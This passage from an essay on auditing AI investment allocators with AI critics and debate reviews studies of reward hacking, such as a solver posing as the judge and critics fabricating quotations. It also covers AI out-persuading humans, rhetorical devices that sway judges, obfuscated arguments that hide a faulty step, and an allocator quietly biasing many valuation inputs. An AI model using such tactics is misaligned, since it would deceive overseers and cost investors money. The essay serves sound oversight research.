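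A less sceptical decision maker can also reach the decision that full information would support, but only if, for every wrong decision, some party would prefer the right one and has the facts to establish it. A critic without access to the file doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a critic rewarded only when the panel rejects a proposal outright. If the right decision is to buy half the stake, such a critic gains nothing by arguing for it, and the allocator would rather buy the whole. The reward should therefore depend on how far the panel changes the decision. The assumption that nobody can lie is reasonable for a quoted lease, but not for a forecast or for a calculation that the panel can't check.

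In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole address a different problem, how to get people to look for evidence at all. In their model, the employer cannot see how much effort goes into investigating, and pay can depend only on the final decision. If a single neutral investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the evidence cancels out, and the employer makes the same decision as if the investigator had found nothing. The employer then can't tell whether the investigator did the work, and an investigator who has found something on one side risks losing the reward by looking at the other. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, avoid this problem, so the employer can get both sides investigated more cheaply. However, each advocate has a reason to conceal evidence that helps the opponent.

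The argument is weaker for AI critics. A fund can decide how much computing time to give the critic, read the log of its searches and test it with planted errors, so it can see more of the critic's effort and need not base the reward on the decision alone. A single neutral reviewer might then be enough. Opposed roles are more useful during training, when rewards determine whether a model learns to search well, and experimenters have tested them at that stage.

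### What critics learn when training rewards winning

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters produced significant gains in judges' accuracy, and that earlier attempts to train them had not.

Kenton and colleagues instead studied whether a critic prevents *reward hacking*, where a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. They trained one Gemini model as both solver and critic. A weaker Gemini model, which they did not update, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

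Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments posing as the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. This is probably the most important finding for anyone who trains an allocator on verdicts, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

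The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The study also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes its statistical confidence too high.

These results required a word limit on critiques. In early runs without one, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, though they left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to fabricate quotations even within the word limit. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the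 judge's weakness.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's answers became more accurate, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's errors grew worse. They point out that the model could already solve most of the experiment's easier problems, so there was less for either side to learn. This might explain the difference, but nobody has isolated the cause. The outcome is worrying for an audit panel even if the proposals improve, because the panel's job is to rule on them correctly.

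It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming and formal mathematics problems, adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking, but selecting the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Arcadia's experiment covered only 28 problems and applied much less optimization pressure than real training, and a solver may need many rounds of training to learn how to beat a fixed critic. If so, a fund that buys a finished critic can use it to review decisions, but should not rely on it while retraining the allocator on the results of those reviews.

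The quality of the judge may matter more than the size of the gap between judge and debater. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school mathematics problems against frozen AI judges, with no critic. Under one judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 57% to 91%, although the smaller model became no more accurate. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply in the end (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 pairings). In both of Wang's preplanned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over the model it judged was fooled sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its advantage.

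Even the strongest of the main judges accepted a solution that was correct until the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

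## Setting the rules of the exchange so that persuasion does not replace truth

A critic that finds a real flaw still has to convince the panel of it while the allocator tries to explain it away. Debate helps only if being right is worth more in front of the panel than being skilful. A simple way to write this down takes its form from the ratings that rank chess players:

ln(odds of a correct ruling) = t + s₁ − s₂

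Here t is the advantage of defending the truth, s₁ is the persuasive skill of the side that is right, and s₂ is the skill of the side that is wrong. If the two sides are equally skilled, only t matters. With t at 1, the panel rules correctly 73% of the time when the sides are equally skilled, 50% when the wrong side is more skilful by 1, and 27% when it is more skilful by 2.

The rules of a hearing can raise t by making true claims easier to confirm, or they can narrow the difference in skill.

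### AI persuaders without an opponent

AI systems are now very skilful persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

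The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than they did. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

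The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers made the AI write like a person. They cut its messages from 294 words to about 55 and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, instead of under a second. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. However, coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims without significantly increasing their persuasiveness, so the number of claims may not be the whole cause.

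None of this measures t, because each participant heard one persuader with no opponent, and the questions were about political opinions with no correct answer. In a hearing, the critic can answer the allocator's claims, and if both are strong AI systems, their skills may roughly cancel out. The opinion changes also faded, from 12.9 points right after talking to the AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

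The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is more worrying for an audit, because auditors may be no better at noticing false claims and would then depend on the critic or a program to point them out.

### Rhetorical devices in a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested persuasion in debates with a known right answer. For each of four short detective stories, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. The two took turns for six speeches, using only facts from the story.

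The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices:

- *Anchoring* keeps returning to the facts that the side presented first, so that they frame everything after them.
- *Fallacies* are faulty patterns of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Jargon* is legal or forensic language that adds no substance.
- *Verbosity* adds words and an extra supporting reason to make the case look more complete.

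Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, because each of the four devices was given to one side at a time, in two versions. This made 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without seeing the story, then chose which suspect was guilty and received a $0.50 bonus if correct.

When the first speaker used a device, 66.9% of participants chose the first speaker's side, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The reported effect is half of this difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using the device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of individual devices were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only about 75 people saw each device, and none of the four effects was statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't show which device a fund should worry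 about most.

Two features of the design may have made the effect larger than it would be in a hearing. First, the researchers showed every altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side with the device and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore describe devices that had already influenced an AI judge. But training an allocator to win an AI judge's approval would select for similar devices. Second, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the device. A live critic could point out that the allocator had offered a false choice, though the study doesn't show whether that would reverse the effect.

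The plain debates did not work well either. In the study, about 51% of readers identified the culprit, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. The researchers chose misleading rival suspects and did not test unaided judges, so the results don't show whether debate helped. But if t is close to zero, a small difference in skill is enough to decide the case.

Warning the panel about such devices may not protect it. About 49% of people who read a plain debate reported noticing bias, compared with 55% of those who read an altered one. Only 30% of the second group correctly named the side using the device. These readers chose that side less often than others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. People who already knew about the device were swayed by it just as often. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling participants beforehand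 that an AI system would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its ability to argue them out of conspiracy beliefs.

### Why stronger persuaders can still help

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, which seems to conflict with these results. In their comparison, both debaters became more persuasive together, so the skill terms cancelled out. The extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, perhaps because the text contained better evidence for that side, and this raised t in the equation. Liu and colleagues gave a device to only one side, which raised one of the s terms without changing t.

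On the scale of the equation, the devices were worth about 0.37. If this held elsewhere and only the wrong side used a device, human judges' accuracy would fall from 88%, the figure in Khan and colleagues' debates, to 84%. The accuracy of a panel that would otherwise be right 60% of the time would fall to 51%. The damage is greatest where the file offers little to check, as with a forecast of freight demand in 2040.

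The rules below therefore matter most for weakly documented claims. They differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Rule | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length limits | Stop a side from winning by volume | Experiments with human and AI judges, with mixed results |
| Simultaneous closing statements | Deny either side the last word | One experiment found second-speaker bias in an AI judge |
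| Few rounds | Save the panel's time | Several experiments, mostly with AI judges |
| Machine-checked quotations | Make true claims easy to confirm | Part of debates that helped human judges |
| Panel questions | Let auditors pursue what they don't understand | Part of debates that helped human judges |
| Plain-language restatement | Remove the benefit of jargon | Inference |
| Neutral labels | Prevent deference to a reputation | Inference |
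| Written reason tied to a document | Direct attention to evidence | Inference, with a weak correlation in its favour |

### Length limits

Experimenters have good reason to limit length. Critics that Kenton and colleagues trained without a limit won by writing more, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study the AI lost its lead when it had to be brief and slow. But a mild limit may do little. In *Just the Facts*, telling the AI to be as brief as possible while still persuasive cut its words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 and its claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cut much more, about four-fifths of the words in each message and two-thirds of the claims. But they also slowed the AI down, so we can't tell from their result how much of the lost lead was due to length.

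A fund could start with the limit of 150 words per turn that Khan and colleagues set for their debaters, and also limit each turn to about three claims. Software should enforce both limits. Hackenburg and colleagues had to adjust their target length every day to get the right average, because their models followed length instructions only loosely.

Limiting the number of claims also protects the allocator. A critic can write in one line that a forecast ignores competition, regulation and the weather, and answering all three properly could take a page. If both sides have the same word limit but can make any number of claims, the side that makes the most accusations has the advantage.

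The 150-word limit makes subtle errors harder to expose, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Showing that a valuation model counts inflation twice, for example, may take more than 150 words. The fund could let either side attach a worked calculation outside the limit if a program can rerun it. Allowing prose attachments would defeat the limit's purpose, because each side would move its argument into them.

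### Who speaks last

When debaters alternate, the second speaker's final argument goes unanswered. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions in front of an AI judge. Each of the six pairings held 290 alternating debates, and in five pairings the second speaker won significantly more than half. Since the questions had no right answers, the study can't show whether this advantage made the judge less accurate.

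Liu and colleagues found the opposite bias in people. Participants chose the first speaker's side in 63% of cases when it was right and in about 59% when it was wrong. That looks like a preference for whoever speaks first, and the researchers interpret it as an order effect. But the order of the sides was fixed within each story, and there were only four stories. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% in one story to 72% in another. Differences between the stories could produce the same pattern. (Among models that were trying to agree on an answer, *When Order Matters* (2026) also reports a bias toward the first speaker.)

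An audit hearing is exposed to biases toward the first and last speakers, and both could favour the allocator. The allocator speaks first, because the critic needs a filing to attack, and it also speaks last if the hearing ends with its reply. If the hearing ended with the critique, the critic would have the last word and the allocator could not correct any misreading of the file.

A reasonable compromise is to alternate critique and reply, then have both sides submit a short closing statement at the same time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns throughout to avoid second-speaker bias, and also swapped the order of the arguments. A fund can show half the auditors the allocator's closing statement first and the other half the critic's first. Neither side should introduce new evidence in its closing statement, since the other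 could not answer it. When both sides write simultaneously, they may not address each other's points, so this format suits closings better than the main exchange.

### The number of rounds

More rounds give the debaters more chances to expose an error but give the auditors more to read. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI judges assessed the safety of other models' answers. The study scored the judges by κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.571 without debate, 0.696 after one round, 0.733 after three and 0.722 after five, so one round produced about three-quarters of the largest gain.

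Other experiments support short exchanges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports no improvement from adding turns, and Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. The exception was Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which benefited from a reply by the solver. The results favoring short exchanges come from models that had not been trained to debate, and trained debaters may make better use of later rounds.

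A fixed number of rounds is also unnecessary. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study decided when to stop, and debates between people took fewer rounds than debates between AI systems. A panel could hear one critique and one reply by default, then ask for another round on a specific claim. It should have to name the document or calculation that the extra round might clarify. Otherwise, an undecided panel may keep asking for more argument when it needs evidence.

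### Quotations, questions and plain language

Verifying quotations is the clearest example of a rule that raises t. Khan and colleagues' software also flagged quotations that did not match the source, and judges were instructed to trust only verified ones. An audit can extend the check to figures by linking each number to a cell in the valuation model.

The software confirms that the words are in the file, but it can't check whether they mean what the speaker claims. "The tenant may renew for ten years" could be an accurate quotation from a lease whose next sentence allows the tenant to leave after two. The panel should therefore see the surrounding paragraph, and the other side should be able to extend the quotation without the added words counting toward its limit. Even then, a side can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. In Liu and colleagues' study, the debaters were told to stick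 to the facts of the story, and judgments still shifted.

Questions from the panel help clear up what the documents leave unclear. Khan and colleagues tested an interactive format in which the judge could comment after each round, and both this format and ordinary debate beat consultancy. In an investment hearing, both sides should answer every question, so that neither gets extra space.

Auditors' questions also reveal what they care about. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge had a personality at odds with a position the model held, the models frequently switched sides to match the judge. They rarely did so without a description of the judge. An allocator that knows one auditor worries about climate risk could emphasise whatever suits that auditor. The fund should withhold the auditors' names, backgrounds and past questions from both systems, and pass on each question without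 saying who asked it.

Plain language should reduce the effect of jargon, though none of these studies tested a rule requiring it. One panel member could restate the disputed claim in a sentence, which the allocator and the critic could correct before the panel rules. For the container terminal, the sentence might be "The tenant can leave in 2030 without paying a penalty." Restating the claim also shows whether the auditors have understood it. Giving the task to a third AI system would save time but add another possible source of distortion. Because simple wording can drop an important legal condition, the panel should keep the original clause beside the restatement.

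Neutral labels are less useful here than in a debate between two answers, because the panel will know which side is the allocator as soon as it defends the purchase. The fund can still hide the models' names and developers so that auditors don't defer to a famous model. But relevant evidence, such as how accurate each system's past probability estimates were, should be in the file, where both sides can dispute it.

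### Making the panel name its evidence

The rules could require a panel to write down, before it gives a verdict, which passage or calculation decides the claim and why. Liu and colleagues offer some support for this. Participants who explained their choice mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave a reason.

That difference depends heavily on one story, about a stolen necklace, in which marks left on a carpet pointed to the culprit. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who did not. In another story, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The explanations were also optional, and people wrote them after choosing, so the study didn't test whether requiring a reason improves a decision. Citing physical evidence didn't protect people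 from the devices either, since 31 of the 45 who cited it in the altered debates chose the side using the device.

The rule also has the drawback of favouring whatever someone happened to document, when an important objection may be that a document is missing. The panel should therefore be able to cite an absence, for example that the file contains no study of rival ports. For a forecast, it can cite the assumption it finds unsupported.

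Scoring arguments on their quality would be a poor way to determine which side is right. Carro and colleagues had a separate AI judge compare individual arguments from the same model. It rated arguments that contradicted the model's own earlier answers as clearer and more relevant, even though models won more debates when they argued in line with those answers. A panel that awards points for clarity could reward the side with the more polished case even if its evidence is weaker.

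### Confident precision in forecasts

Persuasive systems can use exact numbers in finance, which they could not do in the detective stories. A return of 7.5% looks measured, while a range of 4% to 8% looks like a guess, even if the evidence supports nothing narrower than the range.

Arguing may also make the systems sound more confident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) recorded debaters' estimates of their own chance of winning. In 28 four-round debates, the average estimate rose from 49.7% in the opening statements to 58.6% in the closing ones, though it should stay at 50% because only one side can win. In the study's main experiments, the average started at 72.9%. None of the experiments discussed here tested forecasts of investment returns, but these results are still a reason to distrust confidence that an allocator first expresses at the end of a hearing.

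The container terminal shows what a precise figure can conceal. The allocator expects 7.5% if the main tenant renews its lease, and the return falls to 4% if the tenant leaves. As a simplification, let p be the chance of renewal and average the two returns:

7.5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3.5p

The expected return beats the 6% hurdle rate only if p, the chance of renewal, is above about 57%. It is 6.8% if p is 80% and 5.75% if p is 50%. Whether the purchase is worthwhile therefore depends on p, which the panel cannot infer from the decimal in "7.5%".

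The filing should state a range, the one or two assumptions that most affect the result, and a probability for each. The panel should see the probabilities both systems recorded before the hearing beside any stronger language in the speeches. To change a probability, the allocator should have to name the new evidence. Scoring the recorded figures later discourages exaggeration, but a range can also be too wide to be useful. A forecast that the return will be between −10% and 25% will rarely be wrong. The fund can guard against this by asking for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, then checking over many forecasts whether about 80% of the results fall within them.

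### When to publish the transcript

Savers and citizens have good reason to read these debates, but publishing one before the trade could cost them money. Suppose the terminal would pay a steady €30 million a year indefinitely, a 7.5% return on €400 million. At the 6% hurdle rate, the same income is worth €500 million. A seller who reads the filing would learn that the fund could pay €100 million more and still meet its target.

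Other investors could buy listed shares before the fund does and push up the price. The critic's objections could also move prices. If publishing the critique lowers the price of a €2 billion holding by 2% just before the fund sells it, the fund loses €40 million. A false objection could also hurt the company and its other shareholders.

The fund could instead publish a *cryptographic hash* of the transcript on the day of the hearing. This is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code. When the fund later releases the transcript, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the fund hasn't altered it. The file should include a long random string so that outsiders can't guess a short or predictable ruling and check the guess against the code.

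The fund also has to fix the release date by a rule set in advance, or it could keep postponing the release of embarrassing transcripts. For a listed holding, the date could be a fixed number of days after the last trade. For an illiquid purchase, it could come after the deal closes. Rejected proposals need a longer delay because the fund may return with a lower offer, but they should still have a final date. If a contract prevents the fund from releasing a passage, the fund can black it out and release the rest.

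If transcripts are published only after a delay, outsiders can't point out a mistake in time to stop the purchase. Meanwhile, auditors, staff and AI suppliers hold information that could move a price, so the fund must log who reads each transcript and bar them from trading on it. Once the transcripts are published, a developer could use them to teach the next allocator which arguments this panel accepts, even if the fund never decided to train on its rulings.

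## Narrowing a large dispute to a point the panel can check

Word limits keep a hearing readable, but a $20 billion valuation may rest on dozens of assumptions, too many for a panel to hear argued. In *recursive debate*, the two sides narrow the dispute themselves. The allocator splits its main claim into a few supporting claims, the critic picks the one it disputes, and the allocator splits that claim in the same way. They continue until they reach a *leaf claim*, one small enough for a panel member to check directly. A *claim tree* with four branches at each of three levels has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 leaves, but the panel reads only the 12 supporting claims along the disputed path and checks one leaf.

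Checking one leaf of the tree can be enough to find an error in the argument. If the supporting claims would together establish the main claim, and the main claim is false, then at least one supporting claim is false. A critic that knows which one can pick it, then pick a false claim beneath it, and so on down to a false leaf. If every claim in the tree is true, the critic can only lead the panel to a true leaf. The critic must also be free to dispute whether supporting claims establish the claim above them, since they may not do so even if they are all true.

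### From a $20 billion price to one clause

In the case of the grid concessions, the allocator values payments that grow at a constant rate forever:

value = next year's payment / (hurdle rate − growth)

With 1% growth, the concessions are worth $1 billion / 0.045, or $22.2 billion. With no growth, they are worth $1 billion / 0.055, or $18.2 billion. At a price of $20 billion, the fund gets a bargain in the first case and overpays by $1.8 billion in the second. Growth has to exceed 0.5% a year for the purchase to beat the hurdle rate.

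Here is the part of the tree that the debate opens up, with the path to the disputed leaf in italics. The contract details are invented.

- *The concessions are worth more than $20 billion.*
  - They will pay the fund $1 billion next year.
  - *The payments will grow by 1% a year after inflation.*
    - *The contracts raise the charges by 1% more than inflation every year.*
      - Every contract contains the same indexation clause.
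      - *The clause makes the 1% increase automatic.*
      - The clause applies for the whole life of the contract.
      - The clause and the hurdle rate use the same measure of inflation.
    - The grid will carry at least as much electricity as it does now.
    - Running costs will rise no faster than the charges.
    - No new levy will take a larger share of the income.
  - The payments will continue indefinitely.
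  - A hurdle rate of 5.5% is right for this purchase.

The panel reads the clause, which allows the operator to apply to the regulator for an increase of up to 1% above inflation. The increase isn't automatic, so the leaf is false. This removes the allocator's reason for assuming 1% growth, and the panel sends the proposal back.

The purchase could still be worthwhile if the regulator approves the increases. Suppose it approves 1% every year with probability p, and otherwise approves nothing. The expected value in billions is then 18.2 + 4.0p, which exceeds the price if p is above 45%. The allocator could file a new case on that basis, with evidence about the regulator's past decisions.

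If the leaf had been true, the panel would have learned only that the critic's chosen objection failed. The panel would still not have checked the other 63 leaves.

A dishonest debater can also try to steer the debate away from the weak leaf. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people, found several such tactics and added rules against them. One tactic is to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. To counter it, they proposed saving a copy of the AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question a copy that doesn't know how the debate continued. A fund could take a copy of the allocator saved before it learned that the critic had found the clause, and ask whether "1% growth" means that the contracts require the growth or merely permit it.

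A debater can also mislead by making true claims that give a false impression, so the rules let its opponent dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. The rules also deduct a small part of a debater's score each time it chooses where the debate goes next, to stop it from returning to the same question forever.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much reading such a procedure can save. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no question correctly, whatever the dishonest side does. The judge can read bits from the question's data and from the debate transcript.

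The method works like a claim tree with every step written out. One side writes down the result of each elementary step in a calculation, and the other names a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that step's number, its result and its two inputs. The result and inputs are one bit each, so for a calculation with s steps the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

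The main theorem is that the questions a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the size of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE, from the 2018 result, plus a limited amount of fixed advice for each input size. Any question that efficient debate can settle can therefore be settled by a judge who reads very little. The judge can't read many fewer bits than this, because even if each bit determines where the judge looks next, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places a judge who reads ℓ bits could look. An answer that depends on all n bits therefore requires at least log₂ n readings, and letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three.

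The paper says that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But that figure is close to the minimum, and by the paper's own formula, a calculation with a trillion steps could need 43.

The theorem measures only how much the judge reads, so the debaters may have to write a transcript as long as the calculation. It also assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly. In the grid tree, the critic's three choices among four claims take six bits to record, but the leaf is a legal clause that somebody has to interpret. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave questions of human judgement and tests on real language models for later work. For a fund, the most important limitation is that the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. A critic with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the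 error.

### When neither side can find the error

In the prime-counting example from the 2018 proposal, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which he can't. A fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose Alice argues that such a number is prime because it has no factors below X and none above X. Bob knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but to say which one, he would have to learn something about the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for the numbers used in cryptography. Alice's argument is an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that is wrong somewhere, although neither debater can point to the faulty step.

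The number example is artificial, and an honest debater could probably explain to the judge why it is suspicious. But Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct similar arguments in ordinary language about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater can pick a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argue both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, because F is false. The debater then supports each statement in the same way, and after six rounds there are 64 leaves, one of which is false. A critic that doesn't know where the error is and picks a leaf at random has a 1 in 64 chance of finding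 it. The panel would have to check 52 different leaves to have an 80% chance of finding it.

A dishonest critic can exploit the same difficulty by claiming that a long, correct argument must contain an error somewhere. In both situations, the panel sees a complicated case, a critic that can't identify a flaw, and a leaf that holds up when checked. In one of the honest physics arguments, one side gave even the most disputed leaf a probability of about 100%, and the other gave it 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to rule correctly, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

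Their evidence consists of worked examples, with no count of how often such arguments succeed. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Today's AI critics may search an argument much more thoroughly than the human debaters did, but AI allocators may also be better at building arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a panel can trust a large argument only if a random search would have exposed its flaws. The argument must therefore be either short or able to survive a few errors. If an argument rests on 64 basic claims and eight must be false to overturn its conclusion, checking five at random gives about an even chance of finding a false one.

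### Twenty slightly favourable inputs

An investment case can be obfuscated even if every claim in it is defensible. Suppose the grid concessions are really worth $18.2 billion and the allocator says nothing false about the indexation clause, but it chooses 20 inputs, such as repair costs, tax rates and electricity volumes, from the favourable end of the reasonable range. If each choice raises the value by 1%, the total becomes $18.2 billion × 1.01²⁰, or about $22.2 billion. This is the same overvaluation as before, but the panel cannot find it by checking a clause.

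This could happen without the allocator intending it, either because its developers trained it to get proposals approved or because it filed the most favorable of many estimates. For some inputs, a small change is enough. With growth near zero, adding 0.05 percentage points to the growth rate raises the value by almost 1%.

In the physics debates, picking the right leaf would have exposed an error. Here, the panel could check all 20 inputs and reasonably uphold every one, because nobody can show that a repair estimate is wrong by so little. Recursive debate makes the problem worse because each round narrows the dispute to a smaller part of the valuation, while the error is in the total.

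A possible remedy is to require the allocator to claim that its inputs are not biased in its favour as a group, so that the critic can dispute the total. Before seeing the filed figures, the critic would write down a central estimate for each input and its source. A program would then count how many filed figures favour the purchase relative to those estimates, and rerun the valuation using the estimates. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, 15 or more of 20 inputs would favour the purchase only about 2% of the time.

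Real inputs share causes, so a lopsided count would be more common by chance than this suggests. The critic could also choose estimates that lean the other way, so the panel should be able to question the critic's sources. No experiment described here has tested this remedy.

### Writing out every step

Researchers have proposed two changes to the debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. In the earlier one, the allocator must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the critic names one step to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. *Doubly-efficient* refers to these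 two savings, for the debater and for the judge.

Many steps depend on judgements that people disagree about. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One AI system decides to exclude a study because of a serious flaw and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If the other system objects, human raters judge that one study. The first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

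When judgements are uncertain, the method requires that small changes in them have a limited effect on the conclusion, which is called a *Lipschitz condition*. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than K × ε, where K is a fixed number. When a purchase is justified only if all 64 leaves are true, K can be as high as 64. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so this case could require about 4,000 times as many as one with K near 1.

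Although the number of human judgements is fixed, it can be very large. With K equal to 1, the protocol as printed requires 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, judgements of the disputed step. The researchers chose these constants to make the proof work, so an audit would not need to use them, but the theorem doesn't show that a few auditors are enough.

Much of a valuation can practically be written out in full. An AI critic can read a spreadsheet with 5,000 formulas and every contract behind it, then name the one cell or clause that is wrong. This is another reason to give the critic the full working model.

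The method doesn't cover everything an allocator may know. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of an argument that people can judge may be too long to write, even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. An allocator may also have learned from thousands of earlier deals that a certain kind of regulator tends to refuse increases, but be unable to break that knowledge into steps. And people couldn't tell whether a forecast of electricity demand in 2050 is right, however carefully they read it. The paper also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and it leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

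### Estimating the doubt instead of locating the error

The later proposal doesn't require the critic to know where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced *prover-estimator debate*, in which the allocator would be the prover and the critic the estimator. The prover splits its claim into supporting claims, as before. The estimator then gives a probability that each one is true, and can also say how they depend on one another. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and splits the claim in turn. A person judges the claim at the bottom of the tree.

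Suppose a tree has 64 leaves, one of which is false, and neither side can find it. The critic says that exactly one of the first four claims is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. Whichever claim the allocator picks, the critic gives each of the four claims below it a 15/16 chance of being true, or about 94%. At the last level, it gives each leaf a 63/64 chance, or about 98%. The panel checks the leaf the allocator picks and probably finds it true. The allocator would then win an ordinary recursive debate, but here it gains almost nothing, because its reward depends on how wrong the critic was, and the critic was off by less than two percentage points.

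A critic that gives bad probabilities can lose because its last estimate is far from the panel's judgement, or because its estimates in one round are inconsistent with those in the round before. The allocator earns a reward for either error only if it correctly said whether the critic's estimate was too high or too low. Rewards grow each round so that an honest allocator's later gains outweigh its earlier losses.

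However, a dishonest critic could give the same 75%, 94% and 98% when all 64 leaves are true, and an honest allocator would then gain very little too. The guarantee that a correct argument can win therefore holds only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is small. For a conclusion that needs all four of its supporting claims, ρ is 4, and for one that needs 600 claims, ρ is 600.

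Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can do much better. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

The guarantee for a correct argument also requires *provability*, meaning that some available system could correctly answer every sub-question in the tree. Neither condition is needed to stop a dishonest allocator from profiting on average, so the method errs on the side of rejecting sound but fragile arguments. It also works best with few branches, because going from four to eight raises the paper's bound on the critic's computation about 8,000-fold.

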